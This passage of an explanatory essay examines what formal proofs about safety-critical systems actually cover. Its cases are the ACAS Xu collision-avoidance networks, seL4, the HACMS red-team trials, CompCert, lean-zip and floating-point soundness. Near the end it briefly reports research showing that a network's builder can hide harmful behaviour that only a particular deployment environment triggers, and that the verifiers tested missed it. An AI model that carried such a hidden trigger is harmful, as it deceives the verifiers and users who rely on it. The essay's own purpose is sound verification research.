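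Instead of writing rules for choosing between these, the designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities and every outcome has a penalty. A computer then calculated a score for each advisory in each situation and stored them in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven variables that define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Even after the designers had thinned out the table by a factor of 180, it held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers need something below about 120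 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, solved this by training a single 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table, with 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. The table treats every situation as the nearest one on its grid, whereas the network varies smoothly between grid points and sometimes turned the drone earlier. But running the network was much slower than looking up a table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until separation is lost. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

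These networks are a research prototype, while the standardised system uses lookup tables. In December 2020 EUROCAE, the European standards body, published the algorithm volume of its *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), whose scope statement refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". Its American counterpart, RTCA (2020), issued a standard under the same title that month. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) also describes the certified decision logic as a set of tables.

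Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the prototype networks with the certified tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where they call for a turn. The networks were probably trained on an earlier table, since their table had 120 million situations in all and the certified ones have nearly 90 million for each previous advisory. That would explain some of the disagreement, because the original single network had matched the turns in its own table 90 to 94 per cent of the time. Because the two systems differ, a theorem proved about the prototype, or a fault found in it, does not necessarily apply to the certified system.

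### What Reluplex proved

Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If engineers knew which of the two cases applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear formulas, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could check a property of it. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits.

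Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to avoid trying every combination of unit states. To check a property, the program searches for an input that meets the property's conditions but violates its conclusion. It lets units temporarily break the rule that a unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps breaking the rule. Often, it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. If the search ends without finding such an input, the property holds for every input in the region, apart from a small risk of rounding errors in the program's arithmetic. Simulations can't establish this, because they can test only finitely many of the region's infinitely many inputs. Earlier methods could handle only networks about a tenth of the size.

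The third of the ten properties that the researchers tested concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. In full, it is

If 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v* ≥ 980, and *u* ≥ 960, then the advisory is not "clear of conflict".

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* the direction of the intruder and *ψ* its heading relative to the drone's, both in radians, and *v* and *u* are the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the researchers tested, in just under eight hours of computing.

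The property does not require the turn to be in a useful direction, and a network that advised left now and right a second later would satisfy it. It also contains no equation for how an aircraft moves. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, and in that time even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. Engineers count it as a near mid-air collision when two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, so if these two are at the same height, they will have one whatever the network advises. The property is worth checking, because a network that failed it would be badly wrong, but the proof is compatible with a near-collision in every encounter it covers.

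The results for all ten properties were mixed:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 42 each | Proved |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | Proved |
| 1 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 7 | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8 | 1 | Counterexample |

Katz and colleagues reported all this openly. They decided afterwards that the failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Later descriptions have been less careful. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers applied Reluplex to the networks "to prove a set of ten avoidance meta-properties". A reader would conclude that all ten hold, but Reluplex fully proved only six. The word "avoidance" also overstates what the properties cover, because none of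 the ten states that the aircraft stay apart.

Property 8 shows why the difference between prototype and table matters. It requires the system to either continue a weak left turn or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was that turn. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Boniol and colleagues found that the property holds for the certified table.

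Boniol and colleagues also found properties that fail on the tables, and concluded that several properties proved for the networks do not hold for the real system. That conclusion is stronger than their results support. Most of the failures involve either previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues had not tested the property, or properties that had already failed on the networks or whose checks there had timed out. The only exception is property 1, which limits the score of "clear of conflict". Boniol and colleagues checked a compressed form of the tables that leaves out the scores, so they may have tested a different version of that property.

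### Searching backwards from a collision

A proof that the drone avoids collisions has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the drone's path and the new position changes the next advice. Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still listed a proof "that no collision can happen" as missing. Bak and Tran (2022) set out to provide one but found that the system was unsafe, as they report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

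The model makes collision avoidance as easy as it reasonably could be. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The drone also flies at a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A proof under these assumptions would have been only a first step towards safety in real airspace. But the same assumptions make a counterexample stronger evidence, because sensor noise, a slow pilot or a swerving intruder cannot explain it.

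Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same height throughout. For each group, their program did the following:

1. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
2. Round those earlier situations to a grid and run the networks on them, to see which would really have led to the advisory in question.
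3. Discard the others and go back another second.

If a trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, an encounter can start safely and end in a near-collision. If every trail ends before reaching that distance, the system with rounded inputs is safe. Because rounding can create false alarms, Bak and Tran replayed each suspicious encounter with the original networks and exact inputs. If the encounter was harmless, they repeated the search with a finer grid.

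On a large server, the search usually took less than a minute to find a real counterexample. In one counterexample, the drone flies at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and an intruder approaches from almost directly behind at 1,100 feet per second. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. The positions and speeds that Bak and Tran published imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the drone had flown straight on. But the network starts advising right turns when the intruder is still about 54,500 feet away. These turns cause a near-collision by taking the drone back across the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the two aircraft are about 250 feet apart.

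In another case the intruder is much slower, at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near-collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point the intruder's angle in the network's input jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although its relative position has barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause. Checking a property over one region of inputs would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the advice on each side of the jump may look reasonable by itself.

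### Simulations and a proof for fast drones

The first network had performed well in 1.5 million simulations with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations under their own assumptions, drawing starting positions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

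Random simulation would have revealed the problem but not its extent. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, the fastest drone involved in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near-collision at 882. For aircraft at different heights, the highest speeds were 343 feet per second in simulation and 964 in the backward search. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

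The simulations can estimate how often near-collisions happen, which the search cannot do. A single counterexample disproves the claim that the system always avoids collisions, but the system may still prevent many more collisions than it causes. A safety case would need both kinds of evidence, and it should disclose the encounters in which the system makes things worse.

Bak and Tran completed one proof. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, their program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found a counterexample. Besides assuming straight flight and perfect sensors, the proof has other limits. The speeds it covers are close to the speed of sound, far above those of most drones. It tests the separation only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could enter and leave the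 500-foot zone between tests, although Bak and Tran point out that known methods could fix this. Most importantly, it covers a version of the system that rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before running the networks, so it does not show that the original networks are safe at those speeds.

A manufacturer could meet the last condition by building the rounding into the product, so that the proof covers the delivered version. Bak and Tran suggest this might appeal to certifiers. If its inputs are rounded, a network can receive only finitely many of them, so it behaves like a large lookup table, and a computer can check it by running it on every possible input.

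### Copying the table exactly

If a table is easier to verify than a network, engineers might prefer to compress the table without changing it. Boniol and colleagues did this with binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a chain of yes-or-no questions and store any repeated part only once. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3, and they checked the resulting program against every entry. Since the compressed version keeps only the best advisory, not the scores, it cannot yet combine advice about several intruders.

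Christensen and colleagues kept the network and added a "safety net", a small table of all the situations in which the network gives the wrong answer. The system checks this table first and runs the network only if the situation is not listed. They tested the idea on simplified research versions of the system. In the best designs, the network alone got at least 97 per cent of situations right, and the safety net corrected the rest.

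They describe the result as "100% correct outputs", which is accurate if "correct" means "the same as the table". The result applies at the grid points, and in the version that advises turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. It does not show that the table's own advice keeps aircraft apart, and a safety net would reproduce any dangerous advice the table contained.

### Joining the table or network to the laws of motion

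Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues addressed that question in 2015 for an early version of ACAS X that advised pilots to climb or descend. They used hybrid programs and a theorem prover to prove in which situations a given advisory is safe, under stated assumptions about how the pilot responds and how the other aircraft moves. They then compared these safe regions with the actual table and found situations in which its advice conflicted with their theorem. Like Bak and Tran's counterexamples, these conflicts were in an early version, and the developers had specific cases to examine while they could still change the design.

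Katz and colleagues cited this work in 2017 and suggested combining it with theirs, to verify that following the networks' advice really avoids collisions. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published a method of this kind in 2024. It starts with a proof that an aircraft stays safe as long as every decision remains within certain limits, called a control envelope. The researchers translate the envelope into a property of the network and prove that property with network-verification tools. The argument has the form

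the network stays within the envelope, and the envelope is safe ⇒ the closed loop is safe.

This is the missing connection between the kind of theorem Reluplex proves and the flight of an aircraft. The property comes from the equations of motion, not from an engineer's idea of sensible advice as property 3 did, and it is strong enough to rule out a collision at any later time. On a research benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, the method proved some scenarios safe and listed the regions containing counterexamples in others. The result still depends on the assumptions in the equations, such as how quickly the aircraft responds.

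Such proofs remain difficult for larger systems. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool was both scalable and complete (able to settle every case). They add that the ACAS X standards cover a range of situations up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified versions they studied.

### Certificates for small neighbourhoods

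Many claims that a network is "certified" or "provably robust" refer only to pointwise robustness, which guarantees the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. Katz and colleagues tested this on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the five input variables altered the network's advice. At another, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it.

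Each certificate covers very little. Suppose that every variable is scaled to run over a range of 1, as Julian and colleagues did when training their first network. A change of up to 0.1 in either direction then covers a fifth of each variable's range. With five variables, the certified region is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

of all possible inputs, so it would take more than 3,000 such regions to cover the whole space. For changes of up to 0.025, it would take 3.2 million. A camera image has many thousands of variables, which makes complete coverage hopeless.

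Not every input should have a certificate. As an intruder gets closer, the right advice changes at some point from "clear of conflict" to a turn, and near that point a small change in the input should change the advice. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would have a certificate for every input, but it would be useless because it would never advise a turn.

Researchers disagree about how far these certificates support claims about security against deliberate attempts to fool the network. Andrew Cullen and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply a secure model. One concern is that a certificate does not show whether an input is genuine or manipulated. If an attacker changes an image by more than the certified amount, the network may give a wrong answer and still certify it as robust. They also worry that users will rely on the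 word "guaranteed" without knowing what it covers.

Certificates rule out an entire class of attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Testing a network against known attacks cannot do this, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed such tests. This is an advantage when attackers can make only small changes, but they can often do more. Someone who broadcasts false position reports could move an intruder's apparent position by miles, far outside any certified neighbourhood. A security claim therefore needs separate evidence about what an attacker can do.

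### A camera in the loop

The ACAS Xu networks receive a handful of numbers, and their designers can define each one precisely. A camera image contains thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can write a formula that defines which images show a runway. The networks that interpret images may also have billions of parameters. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to prove properties of the whole loop despite these difficulties. A common test case is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, using a network to estimate from camera images how far it is from the centre line. The requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

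Some researchers replace the camera and the network with a statement about the error in the estimate, called a perception contract. A simple one is

|*s* − *e*| ≤ *r*,

where *s* is the true distance from the centre line, *e* is the network's estimate and *r* is the largest permitted error. Engineers can then prove, with established methods, that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the contract holds. Mitra and colleagues point out that network-verification tools cannot prove the contract itself, because it refers to the true position of the aircraft, which is not among the network's inputs. Engineers have to support it with images for which they know the true position. For automated landing, researchers have used contracts to work out a range of lighting conditions and sun angles in which the landing is safe, which is a useful way to define an operational design domain.

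Another approach treats the network's mistakes as random. Engineers measure how often it makes each type of error on a set of test images, then use a model checker to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The test images must be representative of real operation. Most of the methods in the survey also treat each image separately, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the network is wrong about one image in a hundred and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network is wrong about any given five images is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the glare that spoils one image also spoils the next four, the probability is close to one in a hundred.

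Researchers can also include the camera in the proof by describing it mathematically. One method models the surroundings as a three-dimensional scene made of triangles and uses a formula to give the exact image an ideal camera would take from each position. The proof then covers everything from the scene to the steering, but only for that artificial scene. The largest scenes in the original study had up to 800 edges and took about an hour to analyse, although a later version of the method is much faster. Other researchers train a second network to generate realistic images for each position of the aircraft. They can then prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway for every image the generator can produce. A real camera may produce images the generator cannot, so they also measure how well the generator covers the range of plausible images.

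A valid guarantee about the whole loop may still be too weak to rely on. The survey describes a method that accounts for perception errors and guarantees "75% safety" for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar. The researchers were right to publish the number, because a reader who saw only "formal safety guarantee" would expect the car to be safe in far more than three out of four runs.

Mitra and colleagues conclude that guarantees built on recorded images hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain. Most of the labelled images come from simulators, where the true position is easy to obtain, but real conditions may differ. Developers also keep retraining networks as new data arrive. Researchers have begun work on transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next, but this is still an open problem for systems with cameras.

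## Verified software and everything it runs on

A proof that an aircraft stays on the taxiway assumes that the onboard computer executes the steering program as written. That depends on the processor, the operating system, the compiler and the program that checked the proof, which are all part of the proof's trusted base. VIPER was an early attempt to formally verify a processor. Since then researchers have verified an operating-system kernel, compilers and many libraries, and most of the bugs found later were in parts they had not verified.

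### What seL4's proofs cover

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the computer. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A program running on it can reach another part of the system only through a capability, which combines a reference to an object with a set of rights, such as permission to write to it. A camera program with no capability for the navigation software's memory cannot change that memory.

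In 2009 seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which has the form

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

They later extended it in both directions. Below the C code, they proved for some processors that the machine code does what the C code does. Above the specification, they proved security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's data without authorisation. The complete chain is

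machine code ⇒ C code ⇒ specification ⇒ isolation between programs.

SRI had planned a similar chain for SIFT but did not finish it. seL4's developers finished theirs for one configuration. Their chain uses an automatic tool to compare the compiler's output with the C code, so the proof no longer depends on trusting the compiler. That tool relies partly on provers that give somewhat less assurance than Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the rest.

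### Which versions of seL4 are verified

seL4 runs on many processors, and its build settings switch features on and off. The proofs cover only some of the combinations, which seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with floating-point support | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
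| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Proved | In progress | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, except for a shortcut for common messages | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without that shortcut | Not listed | Not listed |

Hypervisor mode is a processor feature that lets a kernel host a second operating system, such as Linux, inside a virtual machine. Anyone who switches it on to run old software beside new software currently loses the finished security proofs, as does anyone who switches on floating-point support on 32-bit Arm. For the version with extra real-time scheduling features, the developers have verified the design but are still verifying the C code. The version that runs one kernel across several processor cores is unverified.

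In the slides for *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, one of the researchers who verified seL4, warns users against two inferences. One slide crosses out the step from "I have downloaded seL4" to "I have a verified kernel". Another crosses out the step from a verified kernel to a verified system, because a designer can still give the camera program a capability it should not have.

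*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, reports uses of seL4 in aerospace and autonomous aviation. Those reports alone don't show that any particular vehicle runs a verified configuration. "Based on seL4" could mean a kernel with the whole chain of proofs or one with none. Car computers usually have several cores and often host a second operating system, so a manufacturer that cites seL4's proofs should name the exact configuration and the properties proved for it.

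### What the proofs assume

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware, including the caches, behaves as modeled. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory could therefore make the kernel misbehave without contradicting any theorem.

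The assumption about direct memory access is important for vehicles. Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proof assumes that there are no such devices or that they all behave correctly. Otherwise, a faulty driver could instruct a device to overwrite the kernel. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device can reach, but seL4's verified configurations do not yet cover its use. An engineer who connects a device with direct memory access therefore has to verify its driver or find other evidence that the device is harmless.

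The confidentiality proof for seL4 assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers acknowledge that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program may be able to learn something about another program by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, and the theorem does not rule this out. The proof is still valid for the channels in the model, but saying "seL4 keeps secrets" would overstate what it shows.

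According to the seL4 project, assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because with a complete list, anyone deciding whether to trust a system can examine a few specific questions instead of thousands of lines of code. This is largely right, since a reviewer can test 340 lines of assembly thoroughly, and without the proof would have to worry about the other 10,000 as well. But some of the questions are hard, and the project concedes that one part of the list depends on human judgement. Its treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs, assumes that the researchers identified every condition the kernel must meet, which the proof checker cannot confirm.

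The seL4 project's bug record supports both the proofs and the warnings. Its proofs page reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, through more than fifteen years of testing and use. In that time the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore version and virtualisation on x86.

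The count comes from the developers and covers only functional correctness defects, which are departures from the specification. It would not include a specification that failed to match what users needed. The developers test the verified code partly to look for that kind of mistake. Still, very few programs of this size have gone fifteen years without a known departure from their specification.

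### A helicopter under attack

DARPA used seL4 in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to protect vehicles from hackers. Its two main test vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both vehicles before the work began. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the testers easily took over the quadcopter and within an hour had compromised the helicopter, which they could have crashed or sent anywhere.

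Each vehicle had two computers. The flight computer kept it in the air, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and managed the camera. The engineers secured the helicopter's mission computer in stages:

1. They put the old software, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software into several isolated parts with narrow connections between them.
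3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as communications and encryption, in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors.

The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine. The team expected it to contain weaknesses and relied on seL4 to confine anyone who exploited them. This is an efficient use of proof, because a small verified kernel can protect the critical software from a large program that would be impractical to verify.

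Fisher recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and design documents and took part in design meetings. In the later tests, the programme also gave the team full administrator rights inside the camera partition, but the team could not break out of it in six weeks. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with people on board while under two attacks, one from an infected USB device and the other from malicious camera software that tried to change the route. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

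Much of the helicopter's software was not formally verified. The hardware required the flight computer to run VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's kind of verification. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unverified.

The project sensibly limited its scope, but this excluded several ways in which a real enemy might bring down a drone. The team assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, so an attacker who stole that user's identity could do anything the user could. Software also could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio, so the engineers could only specify what the aircraft should do when it lost contact.

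### "Hacker-proof"

Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) reported that key parts of the helicopter's computer system were "unhackable with existing technology". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* described the quadcopter software as "unhackable" after hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to break it. Galois, a company that worked on the project, calls its flight controller "hack-proof" in *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*.

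In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in systems already in service. This is high praise, but it is a much weaker claim than "unhackable".

The correction to the Quanta headline appears in the article's later paragraphs, where Jeannette Wing, then at Microsoft Research, said that researchers were not claiming to prove an entire system correct and called such claims "ridiculous". Three years later, the magazine covered EverCrypt, a verified cryptography library, under a headline that also left out the limits the researchers had stated. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Unhackable Cryptography?* (Schneier on Security, 2019) that the result was not "hacker-proof cryptographic code", and praised the project's own description as more accurate.

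DARPA's *HACMS* overstates the proof more subtly when it describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. The integrity theorem comes closest to that guarantee. But the camera software ran in a virtual machine, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that for Arm processors with hypervisor extensions, the current proof covered only functional correctness. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, for which the article lists no current proof. Cofer and colleagues do not say whether Boeing replaced that computer. On either processor, the integrity theorem apparently did not cover the configuration that confined the red team.

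The article also acknowledges that the tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security" and that the connection to a high-level security analysis was informal. For instance, the researchers had proved correct a model of the program that hands out capabilities at start-up, but not yet the program itself.

The result is still impressive. Expert attackers with every advantage failed for six weeks against software whose predecessor had lasted less than an hour. The design and the kernel's functional correctness give good reasons to think this was more than luck. But the confidence comes from proof, careful design and attack testing together, and a safety case that called it a mathematical guarantee would hide the role of the design and testing.

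### Compilers and distributed systems

Outside testers have also studied how verified software fails. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of C compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The most worrying were "wrong-code" errors, in which the compiler produces a faulty program without warning.

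One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine instructions it generates behave like the original program. Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time. They found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011, and none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler. The bugs they did find were in its front end, which reads the program text and was unverified at the time.

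*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes CompCert's proof as "ensuring the absence of exploitable bugs in the compiler". That is slightly too strong if "the compiler" means every step from source code to finished machine code, because the proof does not cover all of them.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary where verified code relied on unverified code, for example to send messages or save files. The researchers then built a toolkit to test these boundaries, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

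Both studies suggest that once part of a system has been proved, the remaining bugs are likely to be elsewhere. This lets a tester with limited time concentrate on a small part of the system. It also means that the number of proved lines is a poor guide to the remaining risk, which depends mainly on the unproved lines and what they connect to.

### A verified compression program

The same pattern appeared in 2026 with lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is

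for any data under 1 gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This is a strong property because it guarantees that compressing and then decompressing a file under the limit with the program will not damage it. But a program that merely copied its input would also have this property, and the guarantee does not cover damaged or malicious files from other programs. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, but none about the module that reads ZIP archive headers.

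kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The site's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the tester, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude, would not know that the code was verified and give up too early. The agent attacked the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours it completed 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in the code written in Lean, but it did find two bugs elsewhere in the system.

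The first bug was in the unverified archive module. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the module used this number without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), causing the program to run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculates this as a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file requests the largest possible *n*, the result is

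24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The author reported the bug, and a fix was soon awaiting approval.

The post's title overstates the failure about as much as "hacker-proof" overstates success. No Lean proof covered the archive module or the runtime, so neither bug contradicts a theorem. The author described the stripped program as "purely the verified code" before explaining that the archive module had no theorems. If a specialist can blur the boundary between verified and unverified code while writing about it, a buyer who reads only "verified implementation" is unlikely to see it. A safety case that used lean-zip could legitimately cite the proofs, but it should list the archive module and the runtime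 separately.

### A Lean bug outside the proof checker

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described another fault in Lean in September 2026. Its deliberately absurd demonstration was a few lines that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem.

Lean normally accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small program unrelated to an operating-system kernel, has checked every inference. For statements that take a long calculation to confirm, Lean offers a shortcut called `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. This is much faster, but the proof then also depends on the compiler and the compiled code being correct.

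The bug was in the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text. When called to extract one byte at an enormously distant position, the function should return an empty text, as its logical definition does. The compiled version returned the whole text instead. Anyone who used both versions could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, as with SIFT's inconsistent axioms.

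The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom from compiled code. Lean can print the names of the axioms a theorem depends on, including the one the shortcut adds. A published proof without such an axiom does not rely on compiled code, so the bug gives no reason to doubt it. A proof that uses the shortcut is affected only if its calculation ran into this unusual case.

The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days. The problem affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 contains the patch.

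Errors in the kernel would be more serious, because every proof relies on it. Slides from the Lean project list several independent kernels, written by different people in C++, Rust and Lean, that can check the same proof. A mistake in one kernel is unlikely to be repeated in all of them. The slides also include a good example of an openly stated trusted base, for SampCert, a verified library for protecting people's privacy in data analysis. SampCert uses a special translator instead of the Lean compiler for its deployed code, and the slides list that translator as part of the trusted base in the compiler's place.

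### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Neural networks add a further gap between the proof and the machine. Mathematicians define a network with real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example of the consequences:

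2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. The common double-precision format holds 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. If the computer rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. Subtracting first gives 1, so the order of operations changes the answer, which it wouldn't in exact arithmetic.

The order is often hard to control. Chips that run neural networks add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware and the software settings, or even from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two verification problems. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for the intended label minus its score for a rival label, in exact arithmetic. The intended label wins as long as this margin is not negative. For a set *D* of inputs, existing tools try to prove

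for all *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Now let *E* stand for everything about the deployment environment that affects the arithmetic, including the number format, the hardware and the possible orders of operations. Let *r*(*x*, *E*) be the set of all results that the deployed network could produce for *x*. The property that users need is

for all *x* in *D* and all *z* in *r*(*x*, *E*), *z* ≥ 0.

A verifier is theoretically sound if it never wrongly confirms a claim about the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it never wrongly confirms a claim about the network as a real computer runs it. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. For example, suppose a network calculates its margin as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5. The exact margin is 0.5, so a correct proof shows that the intended label wins. But a computer that works from left to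 right and rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ gets −0.5 and chooses the other label.

This differs from the risk of rounding errors in Reluplex, the program doing the checking. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would remove that risk, but the theorem would still apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed one. Szász and colleagues also showed that a network's builder can hide harmful behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment environment, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

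Ordinary networks rarely involve numbers as large as 2⁵³, and rounding usually changes their scores only slightly. It matters most near the boundary between two answers. In principle, engineers can allow for it by proving a larger margin. If the exact margin is always at least *δ*, and rounding can never change the result by more than *η*, whatever the order of operations, then

deployed margin ≥ *δ* − *η*,

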